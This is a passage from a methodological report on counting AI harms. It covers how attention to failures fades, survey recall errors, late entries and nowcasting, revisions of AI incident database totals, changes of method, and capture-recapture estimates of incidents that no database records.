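The first term in the square brackets shrinks quickly and the second slowly. Here is an invented AI failure with N = 100 and weekly rates of p = 0.9, r = 0.1 and q = 0.02:

| Weeks after the failure | Conversation | Records | Total attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 37 | 6 | 43 |
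| 4 | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| 12 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 52 | 0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Conversation has almost ended after a month, and nearly all the attention a year later comes from records. Suppose a second failure causes the same initial outcry, but half as much of the conversation turns into records (r = 0.05 and p = 0.95). After a week it has 40 units of attention, almost as many as the first failure, but after a year it has 1.8, half as many as the first. Long-term memory of a failure can therefore depend less on how shocked people were than on whether anyone wrote a report or book that others go back to.

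Candia and colleagues tested the formula on citations of about 485,000 physics papers and 1.7 million patents, and on online interest in songs, films and athletes. It generally fitted better than the two earlier formulas they compared it with. But they measured decay over years, so the weekly rates in the table are only an illustration. The conversation phase lasted from about 5.6 years for music to 20 to 30 years for biographies. For songs, films and athletes, they compared items of different ages at one point in time, so they did not observe the same song losing listeners.

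Igarashi, Okada and colleagues (2022), in *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point*, proposed an alternative for daily data:

**S(t) = C₁e^(−βt) + C₂t^(−α)**

C₁ and C₂ set the sizes of the two parts, while β and α set how quickly they fade. The first part still shrinks by a fixed percentage each day, but the second is a power law, which fades more and more slowly. With the typical values for aviation accidents (β = 0.45 and α = 0.31), the first part halves every day and a half. The second part halves between day 30 and day 300, and would halve again by about day 3,000. The second part became larger than the first after 10 or 11 days for aviation accidents, earthquakes, mass murders, terrorist attacks and the deaths of well-known people.

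The two formulas fit the data almost equally well. For aviation accidents, the median R² (1 is a perfect fit) was 0.85 for the power-law formula and 0.82 for Candia and colleagues' formula. They would give very different predictions for a failure from ten years ago, but Igarashi and colleagues' data stop at 300 days.

The study also kept only events whose page views peaked within five days and reached at least 1,000 a day. This left 123 of 403 terrorist attacks. The 10-day pattern therefore describes events that drew a lot of attention within days. It may apply well to a fatal robotaxi crash, but the Dutch affair came to light over years and would probably have failed the five-day test.

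### What people get wrong when someone asks them

Researchers can use surveys to ask people about harms that no journalist covered, but they have known since the 1960s that people's answers about the past contain large, systematic errors.

People forget even quite important events. Cannell, Fisher and Bakker (1965) interviewed Americans whose hospital stays they could check against records. The patients failed to mention about 3 per cent of stays that had ended in the previous ten weeks, but about 42 per cent of those from nearly a year before.

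People also misdate what they remember, which psychologists call telescoping. They tend to place events from more than about three years ago too close to the present, and more recent events too far back. Overall, surveys pick up too many events because people include some from before the period in question. Neter and Waksberg (1964) asked American households about home repairs. In some interviews, they first reminded people of the jobs they had reported in an earlier interview, so that nobody would report them again. Without the reminder, people reported roughly 40 per cent more jobs.

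The third error is misjudging how common something is. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) played people recordings of lists of names. One list had 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men. Of the 99 people who judged whether a list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names. They seem to have judged frequency by how easily examples came to mind, a shortcut known as the availability heuristic.

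Suppose a survey asks, "Has an AI system harmed you in the past 12 months?" Respondents forget a quarter of the harms from that period and wrongly include a third of those from the year before.

| | First survey | Second survey, a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Harms in the past 12 months | 100 | 120 |
| Of these, harms people remember | 75 | 90 |
| Harms in the 12 months before that | 60 | 100 |
| Of these, harms people misdate and include | 20 | 33 |
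| Harms reported | 95 | 123 |

The first survey is almost right because the two errors nearly cancel out. The second shows a rise of 30 per cent when the true rise was 20 per cent, even though people's memories were no worse. Misdated answers carried the earlier jump from 60 to 100 harms into the later survey. A survey like this can therefore show rapid growth for a while after growth has slowed.

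Errors in recalling AI harms would probably differ by type of harm. Someone who lost their savings to a cloned voice will remember it for years, though they may well misremember the year, while someone who got bad advice from a chatbot about a tax form might forget it within weeks. A survey would then make AI harm look more severe, on average, than it was. Memory tests also can't recover harms that victims never connected to AI.

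Survey questions about the world are a worse check on a news-based database than questions about the respondent. If an interviewer asks whether AI scams have become more common, the answer will depend heavily on how many scam stories the person has seen lately, so the answers and the database would both rise and fall with coverage. A panel of experts listing the worst AI failures of the past decade would have the same problem. Their list would be a useful starting point for a search, but it would be full of famous companies for much the same reason that Tversky and Kahneman's lists seemed full of famous people.

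Survey designers can reduce these errors by interviewing the same people twice and using the first interview to rule out older events, as Neter and Waksberg did. They can also ask about shorter periods and specific events, such as a payment the person regrets, before asking whether AI was involved. A bank statement or an email can then confirm the date.

### When a harm stops being news

Journalists lose interest in whole types of harm as well as in individual failures. There is some direct evidence of this for AI, though most of it could also be explained by a fall in harm.

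The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted the news in AIM into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. Some themes took up a growing share of the coverage, some came and went, and others declined. But total coverage was growing, so a theme's share could fall even as journalists wrote more about it. For example, if privacy stories went from 100 out of 1,000 one year to 150 out of 3,000 a few years later, their share would fall from 10 to 5 per cent.

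It is also unclear whether incidents as a whole make up a shrinking share of AI news. The OECD says in a note on AIM's website that their share has fallen, but in a January 2026 talk about the same system, it described the share as stable while the number of incidents rose. The two statements may cover different periods, and neither supports a firm claim that journalists have become tired of AI failures in general.

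*Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) used software to group AIID reports by topic. Robots and self-driving cars were both prominent from 2015 to 2018. Coverage of robots then fell sharply, while self-driving cars remained a clear group in every period. By 2019, attention had moved towards systems with wider social effects, such as predictive policing, and in 2023 generative AI became the main focus.

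Chen and colleagues suggest that journalists moved on from robots because robot accidents affected relatively few people. That's plausible, but robots may also have become safer, or AIID's contributors may have stopped looking for those stories. The analysis covers only reports submitted to the database, and Chen and colleagues attribute a dip in 2022 to data collection rather than a decline in incidents.

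More recent figures have the same problem. Booth reports that deepfake video has produced more AIID incidents since 2023 than autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation combined, although these were among the most common systems before then. Reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025. AI-generated misinformation itself probably didn't decline that year, since the tools had become much cheaper and better. Editors may have decided that another fake picture was no longer a story. Whether discrimination itself declined is harder to guess. Atherton, an editor at AIID, warned in Booth's article against letting present harms become "part of the background noise".

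Fading news coverage can greatly distort an incident record. Suppose chatbots invent a company's refund policy in 40 cases a year, and newspapers cover half of them because such cases are new. Three years later there are 400 cases a year, but newspapers cover only one in twenty. A database that relies on this coverage would add 20 incidents in each of those years, showing no increase even though the number of cases had grown tenfold.

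The kinds of cases journalists cover would probably change as well. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that the worst AI incidents are becoming more severe, contrasting invented refund policies in 2022 with wrongful death suits in 2025. The deaths are real, and the worst case on record can become worse regardless of how minor cases are covered. But if journalists stop covering invented refund policies, the average recorded incident will become more severe even if the average actual incident does not. To tell whether incidents are actually becoming more severe on average, a record-keeper needs a source that doesn't depend on novelty, such as complaints to a consumer regulator.

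Fading interest can also affect entries for early years, if editors go back and add only the old cases that people still talk about.

### What keeps an AI failure in memory

None of the attention studies above was about AI failures, so applying them to well-known AI cases is reasoning by analogy. The analogy is stronger for some cases than for others.

Tay was a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day, after users got it to post racist messages. The incident was sudden and public, like a crash, so it is reasonable to guess that interest fell steeply within about ten days. It had no identifiable victim and led to no trial. If the findings about crashes also apply to Tay, most new readers come to it when another chatbot fails in public.

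The first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian is closer to the cases in the aviation data. An Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Federal investigators published their findings in November 2019, and the car's safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, more than five years after the crash. Both events gave journalists a reason to retell the story.

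Inquiries and trials produce news, which restarts public conversation about a failure. García-Gavilanes and colleagues saw something similar in their 2016 study, where the discovery of a plane's black box could cause a second peak in views that their fitted lines did not capture. Inquiries also produce detailed records, such as the official reports Carl Macrae used to study the Uber crash. Candia and colleagues' formula does not account for a delayed inquiry, because it assumes that all records come from the original conversation.

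Robodebt does not fit the crash pattern well. Under this Australian government scheme, an automated system spread welfare recipients' annual income evenly across the year and wrongly claimed that many of them owed money. The scheme ran for several years, and there was no single day on which everyone heard about it. A royal commission reported in July 2023, after the scheme had ended. The Dutch affair also built up slowly. In cases like these, attention probably peaks when officials or politicians respond, which can be years after most of the harm. Dating the harm by the peak in searches would then give the wrong year.

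Anniversaries seem to revive little public attention. In *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media*, West, Leskovec and Potts (2021) tracked mentions of 2,362 public figures for a year after their deaths. Mentions in the news typically rose to about 95 times their earlier level, fell steeply for around 30 days and then levelled off, with a small second spike on the first anniversary. Igarashi and colleagues also noticed a rise in Wikipedia views around day 365. An anniversary probably helps most when somebody uses it to publish new information or make a demand.

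West and colleagues also found that, among the 870 people with complete data, those who died young or of unnatural causes had larger boosts in mentions, both immediately and over the following year. This fits the common belief that a named victim, especially a young one, keeps public attention on a case. But the evidence is quite weak for AI harms, because everyone in the study was already known to the media, unlike Elaine Herzberg. For a private person, attention may depend more on whether relatives or campaigners keep telling the story, as the families in Westfield, New Jersey, did after fake nude images of girls circulated at a school.

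*Collective Memory in the Digital Age* (Yasseri, Gildersleve and David, 2022) describes collective memory as something that groups maintain and that always reflects their present needs. Victims seeking compensation have a reason to keep a case in public view, as does a politician who wants a new law. A lender that has quietly replaced a biased credit model has no such reason, and its rejected applicants may not know that they form a group.

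A researcher could replace much of this analogy with data fairly cheaply. They could choose AI failures from a fixed list, so that well-remembered cases did not dominate, and download daily views of any Wikipedia articles about them, including the Dutch edition for the Dutch affair. They would need to adjust the views for total Wikipedia traffic, as in the 2016 crash study, particularly since many people now ask a chatbot instead. Marking the dates of lawsuits, inquiries and new failures of a similar kind on the same chart could show which of these events brought readers back. A short recall survey could then test whether people who never look up Tay or Robodebt have forgotten them or already remember them well enough.

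## Keeping past years comparable

Past years' totals keep changing because editors add, merge and remove entries, and because the rules for what to include change. A claim that AI did more harm in 2025 than in 2023 therefore depends partly on when someone counted each year's entries and which rules they used.

### The thin early years

AIID began collecting in 2018, so its editors had to look back for older cases. Its *Initial Collection Methodology* describes how the research assistant Sam Yoon did this. Yoon started with links that Yampolskiy and Olsson had assembled, searched Google for keywords from them, and read the promising results on the first three pages. Relevant articles went into the database, along with other incidents that turned up during the search. Yoon left out some cases because they were hypothetical or academic, or had caused no real harm.

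This was a sensible way to start, but it favoured failures that resembled those already listed and whose coverage still ranked highly on Google years later. Yoon would probably have missed a case that only one local newspaper covered in 2013. The rule about real harm also excluded at least some near misses, which AIID now counts, so the early years may look safer than they were.

The number of articles per incident also suggests that the first entries were mostly famous cases. The AI Incident Database started with more than 1,000 reports, and a graph by McGregor and colleagues shows somewhat under 100 incidents at its launch in November 2020, or more than ten reports per incident. By October 2025 it had about 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports, or between four and five reports per incident. Part of the difference could be that the first collectors looked for more articles on each case.

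When early totals are small, finding a few more old cases can greatly change long-run growth figures. In 2024, Stanford HAI reported that incidents had grown more than twentyfold between 2013 and 2023, to 123, which implies about six in 2013. If editors found five more cases from 2013, the increase would be about elevenfold. Stanford HAI warns that earlier incidents may be under-reported.

Editors kept adding incidents from earlier years after the database launched. McGregor and colleagues wrote in December 2022 that the database had more than doubled that year, to slightly over 400 incidents, so it had gained more than 200. In June 2023, the VPN company Surfshark (2023) counted 91 incidents dated 2022, so more than half of the 2022 additions were about earlier years. A graph of the database's size mostly reflects how much work its editors did, but it is easy to mistake for a graph of how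 many incidents occurred.

### Late entries and the correction for them

Reporting delay is the time between a harm and its entry in the record. It includes the wait for a first article and the wait for someone to add that article to the database. The AI Incident Database's "Reporting Lag" page charts only the first wait, but yearly totals depend on both. For example, Atherton's search for older coverage from Kosovo added several AI-generated videos from 2025 to the database in 2026.

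*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an average delay of 170 days for 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles. A crash happens on a known day and often in public, so the delay for more private harms could well be longer.

Some incidents enter the record years after they happen. Of the first 122 incidents on Atherton's list for May to July 2026, 37 are dated 2025 and another ten are older. One of those ten is the wrongful arrest of a woman in Maryland in June 2021, in which police allegedly relied on facial recognition.

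Abraham and colleagues borrow a method from public health called nowcasting, which uses past delays to estimate how many recent cases have yet to appear. Here is a simple version with invented numbers:

| | Count at the end of the year | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older year | 200 | 260 | 280 |
| New year | 300 | 390 (estimate) | 420 (estimate) |

At the end of the older year, the database held 200 of the 280 incidents it would eventually have, or 71 per cent. If the same is true of the new year, its first count of 300 is also 71 per cent of the final total:

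**estimated final count = first count ÷ share of incidents normally recorded by then**

This gives 300 ÷ 0.714, or about 420. Someone who compared the new year's first count of 300 with the older year's final count of 280 would report a rise of 7 per cent, but comparing the two first counts, or the two final ones, gives 50 per cent.

The correction assumes that delays stay the same. If the editors hired help and recorded 85 per cent of incidents by the end of the new year, the final total would be about 353, well below the estimate of 420. The correction also assumes that the older year's count stops growing after two years, which Atherton's list gives reason to doubt for AIID. And it estimates only what the database will eventually hold, so it leaves out incidents that no one ever reports.

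Multiplying counts by a correction factor also works badly for small categories. In the autonomous vehicle data, 57 per cent of the 128 months had no incidents, so a factor of 1.4 would leave those months at zero. For a category this small, a yearly correction is safer than a monthly one, though it will still be rough.

### AIID's totals for 2022 to 2025

Published counts show how real AIID totals changed over time. Surfshark's *2023 was a record year for AI incidents* (2024) uses data from 16 January 2024, and The National's *When AI goes wrong* (2025) gives a total for 2024 as of July 2025. The other figures come from Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index.

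| When counted or published | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023, Surfshark | 91 | | | |
| January 2024, Surfshark | about 93 | 121 | | |
| April 2024, Stanford HAI | about 93 | 123 | | |
| April 2025, Stanford HAI | | about 149 | 233 | |
| July 2025, The National | | | 265 | |
| April 2026, Stanford HAI | | | 233 | 362 |

The figures marked "about" are calculated from published growth rates. For example, Stanford HAI reported 233 incidents in 2024, 56.4 per cent more than in 2023, which puts the 2023 total at about 149 (233 ÷ 1.564). *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) also gives 149 for 2023.

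The total for 2023 therefore rose by 26, or 21 per cent, between two editions of the same publication. This is a net change, so readers can't tell from the published totals whether editors added 26 incidents or, for example, added 30 and merged or removed four.

These totals also allow a rough test of the delay correction. The total for 2022 grew by only 2 per cent between June 2023 and early 2024. A researcher who expected the same growth for 2023 would have predicted a revised total of about 126, far below the actual 149. The test is a little unfair because the first count for 2022 was already about six months old. The editors' workload had also changed. Atherton wrote in February 2025 that they had got through much of the initial backlog by around November 2024, and clearing a backlog can add many old incidents at once.

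If the total for 2025 also grows by 21 per cent, it will reach about 438. The 37 late entries on Atherton's list would already bring the total to 399, unless editors have merged or removed some of them. The total will probably end up above 400, but the 21 per cent correction is too unreliable to give a precise figure.

#### Two similar growth rates that aren't comparable

Stanford HAI's figures put growth at 56 per cent in 2024 and 55 per cent in 2025, which looks very steady. But the 2025 edition compared the first count for 2024 with a revised total for 2023, while the 2026 edition compared the first count for 2025 with the original, unrevised total for 2024. Using the same kind of comparison for both years gives a different picture:

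| Comparison | Growth in 2024 | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 56% (149 to 233) | 55% (233 to 362) |
| First count against first count | 89% (123 to 233) | 55% (233 to 362) |
| Revised total for the earlier year against first count | 56% (149 to 233) | 37% (265 to 362) |

Recorded incidents grew more slowly in 2025 by either consistent method of counting, but this is only moderate evidence of a slowdown. The editors caught up with their backlog in late 2024, which probably raised that year's first count, and The National doesn't explain whether its figure of 265 is a count by date of harm.

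Some claims are true under any of these choices. *The Watchtower Imperative* states that documented incidents have more than doubled since 2023, which is correct whether the 2023 figure is 123 or 149.

#### A fall that was partly delay

Surfshark's January 2024 count had 54 incidents in the first quarter of 2023 and 33, 14 and 22 in the next three. These add up to 123, two more than Surfshark's total for the year. Surfshark suggested that companies were starting to prevent incidents. But the last quarter had ended only 16 days earlier, so late entries were bound to be missing.

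But delay probably doesn't explain the whole fall. Even if all 26 incidents that editors had added by the 2025 edition came from the second half of the year, that half would have had 62 incidents, compared with 87 in the first. Companies may have improved, or journalists may have lost some of their early interest in ChatGPT's mistakes.

### When the rules change

AIM changed its method in November 2024. The OECD's description of the old method and its current description differ in almost every important respect:

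| | Before November 2024 | Since November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as AI | Any system that takes over part of a decision, including a very simple statistical credit score | A machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs |
| What counts as an incident | An unexpected or unintended event that leads to harm, potential harm or abnormal performance | An event in which the development, use or malfunction of AI leads to actual harm |
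| What the software reads | Single sentences that mention two named things, such as a company and a product | A summary of the event, then the articles |

These changes add some events to the count and remove others. A robot that behaved strangely without hurting anyone could be an incident under the old definition but is at most a hazard under the new one. A deepfake scam that worked as the criminals planned easily fits the new definition, but it is hard to call it "unintended". A simple credit-scoring formula counted as AI before and may not now, depending on what "infers" means.

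The old software may also have raised more false alarms than its test results suggest. The OECD tested it on 245 sentences about incidents and 94 that only resembled them. The software found 90 per cent of the real ones, and 11 per cent of the sentences it flagged were false alarms. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged nearly three in ten of the 94. Irrelevant stories make up a much larger share of real news than of this test, although most are easier to rule out, so well over 11 per cent of the older AIM entries could be false alarms.

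The OECD is now applying the new method to the older entries, which should remove many of these errors. But it describes doing this only for incidents and hazards that AIM had already collected. Unless it also searches the old news again, the events that the first software missed will stay missing. The combined total of incidents and hazards for those years could then only fall, making growth since 2024 look steeper.

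Individual AIM entries, by contrast, may change too little. The software currently writes each summary and severity label when it adds the event, so if a pedestrian dies of their injuries three weeks after a crash, the entry could still describe a non-fatal injury. The OECD also plans to add public submissions and court rulings to AIM, which would raise the total again even if AI caused no additional harm.

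A publisher can also switch databases. Stanford HAI's *Technical AI Ethics* (2023), a chapter of the AI Index, used AIAAIC and reported a 26-fold increase in incidents and controversies since 2012. The 2024 edition of the Index used AIID and reported a 20-fold increase since 2013. The two figures count different things, so the lower one is not a downward revision, though a reader comparing them might take it for one.

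Sometimes only the description of a database changes. Stanford HAI's 2024 and 2025 editions describe AIID as tracking "ethical misuse of AI", while the 2026 edition refers to cases where AI caused or nearly caused harm. AIID already included near harm in 2022, so the new wording isn't evidence of a new inclusion rule.

### Linking an old method to a new one

The standard way to connect two methods is to apply both to the same period. A record-keeper takes all the news from, say, 2024, counts the incidents under the old rules and the new ones, and divides the new count by the old one. This ratio, the link factor, can then convert earlier totals to the new basis. Here is an invented example:

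| Incidents in 2024 | Old rules | New rules | Link factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car crashes | 300 | 300 | 1.00 |
| Deepfakes | 200 | 350 | 1.75 |
| Total | 500 | 650 | 1.30 |

If the record-keeper then counts 780 incidents in 2025 under the new rules, growth is 20 per cent (650 to 780). Without the overlap, the record-keeper could only compare 780 with the old count of 500 and would report growth of 56 per cent.

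A single conversion factor can be badly wrong for years whose mix of incidents differs from that of the overlap period. Suppose the old rules found 190 crashes and 10 deepfakes in 2020. Multiplying the total of 200 by 1.30 gives 260, but converting each type separately gives 190 + 17.5, or about 208, because the new rules mostly affect deepfakes, which were rare that year. Separate factors for each type of harm are therefore much safer, provided each type has enough cases in the overlap period.

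The old and new methods must start from the same raw news, including articles that one of them rejects. If the new method is run only on articles the old one accepted, it can remove incidents but never add any. The record-keeper should also compare the lists case by case, because two methods could each find 500 incidents but have only 350 in common, and the totals would not show the difference.

If the original text still exists, recoding every old record is better than using a link factor. MIT's tracker did this when it replaced its 0–10 severity scale with a five-point one, according to the *June 2025 Update of AI Incident Tracker* (2025). The new version of the tool reclassified the whole dataset, up to Incident 1116. Recoding makes severity ratings comparable across years, but it can't add incidents that nobody collected.

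Replacing a language model is also a change of method, even if the instructions stay the same. In a pilot study, MIT had two experts code incident reports independently and compared their coding with that of eight language models. A record-keeper could keep a similar set of expert-coded incidents and run every new model on it before switching. AIM's current method depends on three OpenAI models. If OpenAI withdrew them, the OECD could no longer run the old and new models on the same incidents.

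### Sources that disappear

Recoding old incidents requires the original articles, but many web pages disappear. The Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 38 per cent of web pages from 2013 were no longer accessible a decade later, and that 23 per cent of news pages had at least one broken link.

If each article about an AI incident had a 38 per cent chance of disappearing within ten years, independently of the others, an incident with one article would have that same chance of losing its only source, while an incident with five would have a less than 1 per cent chance of losing them all. In practice, articles would often disappear together, for example when a newspaper closes its website. But obscure incidents would still lose their evidence more often than famous ones, and they are already the least likely to be recorded.

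AIID collects the full text of each article, so an editor can still check a claim after the web page is gone. This helps less with deepfakes, where the main evidence is a video that the platform may have deleted.

Automatic copying may also become harder as websites restrict the collection of data for AI training. Stanford HAI cites research that found that, among actively maintained sites in one large web collection, the share of text under such restrictions rose from 5–7 per cent to 20–33 per cent between 2023 and 2024. The restrictions are aimed at AI developers, but depending on their wording, they could also stop an incident database from saving articles automatically.

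#### If a database loses its funding

The databases themselves can disappear. In January 2026, McGregor wrote that AIID's hosting costs had jumped in December, when traffic exceeded its servers' free capacity. He was looking for sponsors, mainly among companies that sell risk and compliance services, because he doubted that philanthropic grants suited routine maintenance.

The existing data would probably survive a closure, because somebody has likely kept a recent copy. Paeth and colleagues note that anyone can download a snapshot of the whole database, and McGregor reports that traffic in November 2025 alone was equivalent to nearly 80,000 complete downloads.

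But a saved copy would miss any entries added later. In the invented example above, a database that closed at the end of the new year would stay at 300 incidents for that year instead of reaching about 420. Its last year or two would always look too low, which a later reader could mistake for a fall in harm.

Sponsorship poses a subtler risk. McGregor offers sponsors direct input into the database's development. If compliance companies encouraged AIID to collect more of the incidents that worry their customers, such as invented legal citations, the record might become more useful to those companies but less comparable with earlier years. AIID could limit the damage by publishing which searches it added and when.

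### A procedure for a long-run record

1. Save a complete, dated copy of the database on the same day every year, and never overwrite an old copy. Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026) does something similar for the published totals, recording the date of its version, the date of access and the date Stanford HAI published the source. Compare years at the same age, such as three months after each year ended, and publish the revised totals beside the first ones.
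2. Give every incident separate dates for the harm, the first public report and the entry in the database. Mark any date that is uncertain. AIID's Incident 1509, about a man who lost £140,000 to a deepfake scam, is dated 1 January 2020, which may simply mean that the editor knew only the year. If an editor later moves an incident to another year, keep the old date as well.
3. Store a copy of every source on the day it enters the record, including images and video where the law allows, and keep a second copy with another organisation. Save rejected articles too, because a future change of definition may bring some of them back.
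4. Write down every change that could affect a total: new definitions, models, search terms, news suppliers and staff, as well as each merger, removal and change of date. A useful entry might read "12 May 2027: merged two reports of the same robotaxi crash; total for 2025 falls by one." Before any change of method, code at least a year of news under both sets of rules.

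## Estimating how many incidents are missing

Researchers can estimate how many incidents a database will eventually hold by correcting for late entries. To estimate how many will never enter it, they need a second source on the same kind of harm, such as an official register, another database, a survey, an audit or a company's own figures. All of these methods depend on assumptions that are hard to check.

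### Checking against an official register

The simplest method works when a law makes companies report every case of some harm. The share of those cases that also appear in the database is an estimate of its capture probability:

**capture probability ≈ incidents in both ÷ incidents in the register**

American companies must report certain crashes of automated vehicles to the federal road safety agency, and Mengesha and colleagues put the number of such reports for 2024 at 537. The AI Incident Database's *Waymo's autonomous driving system* page lists two crashes from that year, equal to 0.4 per cent of the federal total. In February a robotaxi hit a cyclist in San Francisco, and on 27 December another collided with a delivery robot in West Hollywood, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 881*.

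This is only a partial match, because it covers one company. Waymo accounts for 68 per cent of the reports in the register. If its share was the same in 2024, about 365 of that year's reports were Waymo's, and AIID had 0.5 per cent of them. Including a collision with a tow truck, which the page lists without a date, would raise that to 0.8 per cent.

Abraham and colleagues found no more than four autonomous vehicle incidents in AIID, across all companies, in any month from January 2019 to February 2025. Four in every month of 2024 would total 48, or 9 per cent of 537. That is a rough upper limit, and the true share is probably much lower.

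A proper count would match the cases one by one, because AIID also includes Waymo incidents that don't belong in a crash register, such as one in September 2024 when two men blocked a robotaxi and harassed its passenger. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that several reports in the register can describe the same crash. If a tenth of the 537 reports were repeats, there would be about 483 crashes, which would barely change the result.

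#### Why the ratio doesn't apply to other harms

The share of crashes that AIID records is a poor guide to the share of scams or biased decisions it records, so this ratio can't give a meaningful estimate for the whole database. Dividing AIID's 362 incidents for 2025 by 0.4 per cent would give more than 90,000 incidents, and dividing by 9 per cent would give about 4,000.

The ratio also depends on how minor an event the register includes. Most of the 537 reports involved property damage rather than injury. California keeps its own register, and a report on the California DMV site describes a cyclist who touched a stationary Waymo in July 2024, then dropped the bicycle and fell. Few newspapers would cover that, but a robotaxi that killed someone would be national news. AIID therefore probably includes a far higher share of fatal crashes than of all crashes, so a researcher should calculate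 the ratio separately for each level of severity.

Even for one kind of harm, the ratio can change over time. Abraham and colleagues compared AIID's monthly incidents with California's mandatory collision reports. California had between 1 and 22 collisions a month, while AIID had no incidents in 54 per cent of months. The correlation between the two was 0.12, and allowing for a delay of up to six months raised it to 0.20 at most. California's figures shifted abruptly to a new level five times, but only two of those shifts appeared in AIID's.

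The comparison isn't exact, because the AIID figures included Tesla crashes and some crashes outside California. With so few incidents a month, chance would also weaken the correlation even if AIID always captured the same share. But AIID alone could not show when collisions in California rose or fell.

### Comparing two incomplete lists

No register exists for most AI harms, but a researcher can compare two incomplete lists using capture-recapture, a method ecologists developed to count wild animals. Ecologists catch, tag and release some animals, and later count how many in a second catch have tags. With incidents, being on the first list serves as the tag.

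Let N be the number of incidents that happened, A the number on the first list, B the number on the second, and m the number on both. The first list has a share A/N of all incidents. If being on one list has no bearing on being on the other, the first list should also have that share of the second list's incidents. So m/B = A/N, which rearranges to:

**N = A × B / m**

If the lists have 300 and 200 incidents and share 60, the first list has 30 per cent of the incidents on the second. If it also has 30 per cent of all incidents, the total is 1,000. The two lists together contain 440 different incidents, so 560 would be missing from both. Chance alone could put the estimate off by about 180 in either direction.

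The lists must cover the same kind of harm over the same period, and the researcher must match their entries correctly. If the researcher failed to match 20 of the 60 shared incidents, m would fall to 40 and the estimate would rise to 1,500. Always treating doubtful pairs as separate incidents would also make the estimate too high.

#### What happens when both lists rely on the news

A more serious problem is that incidents likely to appear on one list may also be likely to appear on the other. Suppose 2,000 incidents happen and 500 of them make the news. Each of those 500 has a 0.6 chance of being on the first list and, independently, a 0.4 chance of being on the second. The other 1,500 have no chance of being on either.

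| | Newsworthy | Never in the news | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 500 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| On the first list | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| On the second list | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| On both lists | 120 | 0 | 120 |

The formula gives 300 × 200 / 120 = 500, which is the correct number of newsworthy incidents but only a quarter of all incidents. The usual margin for chance would be only about 45 either way, so the estimate would look more precise than the one in the first example. A researcher who saw only the two lists could not tell that the estimate left out 1,500 incidents.

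The AI databases have this problem. Richards and colleagues note that AIID and AIAAIC both rely mainly on news and trade media, and Mengesha and colleagues think AIID and AIM probably share many of their sources. The February 2024 collision with a cyclist is in both AIID and AIM (OECD, *Waymo Self-Driving Car Collides with Cyclist in San Francisco, Prompting Regulatory Review*, 2024). AIM also lists a crash that October (OECD, *Waymo Self-Driving Car Crashes into San Francisco Bus, CEOs Attempt Rescue*, 2024) that is missing from AIID's page on Waymo's system. The lists therefore differ enough for the formula to produce an estimate, but that estimate would mostly reflect how many AI incidents journalists cover.

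Lists can also overlap too little. If one database drew only on the English-language press and another only on the Greek-language press, they would share few incidents even if each covered its own press thoroughly, and the estimate would be far too high.

A search of the preprint server arXiv found no capture-recapture estimate for AI incidents, though one may exist elsewhere.

### Models for lists that depend on each other

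With three or more lists, statisticians don't have to assume that the lists are all independent. If there are three lists, a recorded incident can fall into one of seven combinations, such as only the first list, or the first and third. Statisticians can use the number of incidents in each combination to help judge whether two lists share more incidents than chance would produce.

One common approach, a log-linear model, adds a term for each pair of lists that seem to be linked. Another, a latent-class model, assumes that incidents belong to hidden groups, such as widely covered and barely noticed, and that the lists are independent within each group. The researcher uses the number of incidents in each observed combination of lists to estimate the size of each group and the chance that an incident in it appears on each list. Both models then extrapolate to the eighth combination, the incidents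 on no list, but the lists contain no data that could test the extrapolation.

These models can help if every kind of incident has some chance of being recorded. Suppose each of the 1,500 quiet incidents had a 5 per cent chance of being on each list. The lists would have 375 and 275 incidents, with about 124 in common, and the two-list formula would give a total of roughly 830. With a third list, a latent-class model might get much closer to 2,000, because the recorded quiet incidents would mostly appear on only one list, unlike the newsworthy ones. But if the quiet incidents have no chance of being recorded, they don't change the counts for any combination of lists, and no model can estimate how many there are from those counts.

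#### When one list copies another

A model also can't help when one list contains the other. In that case m equals B, the formula reduces to N = A, and the larger list appears to be complete.

Kolomiiets (2026) had this problem with *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus*, which covers 279,485 aviation accidents and incidents from 128 sources. Kolomiiets planned to compare the corpus with two global compilations, the Aviation Safety Network and the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, and estimate how many events all three had missed. But the corpus already contained both compilations, which were the primary sources for 20 per cent of its entries. Kolomiiets dropped the estimate, explaining that a term for dependence can adjust for a link between separate lists, but not for a corpus that contains the lists it is compared with.

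The same would happen with some AI records. MIT's tracker takes its incidents from AIID, and Allmendinger and colleagues' list of 9,001 includes AIID's incidents. Comparing either with AIID would suggest that nothing was missing.

Partial copying is harder to spot. In the first example, the lists had 300 and 200 incidents and shared 60. If the second list's editors added 50 incidents copied from the first, the second list would have 250 incidents, the lists would share 110, and the estimate would fall from 1,000 to about 680. Anyone who may want to use capture-recapture later should record how each entry first reached the list, so they can leave out the copied ones.

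### An estimate of missing shipwrecks

Zens and Sigman (2026), in *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*, used the Missing Migrants Project, a database run by the UN's migration agency. It recorded 1,562 deadly incidents on the route from February 2014 to December 2025, in which 25,712 people died or went missing.

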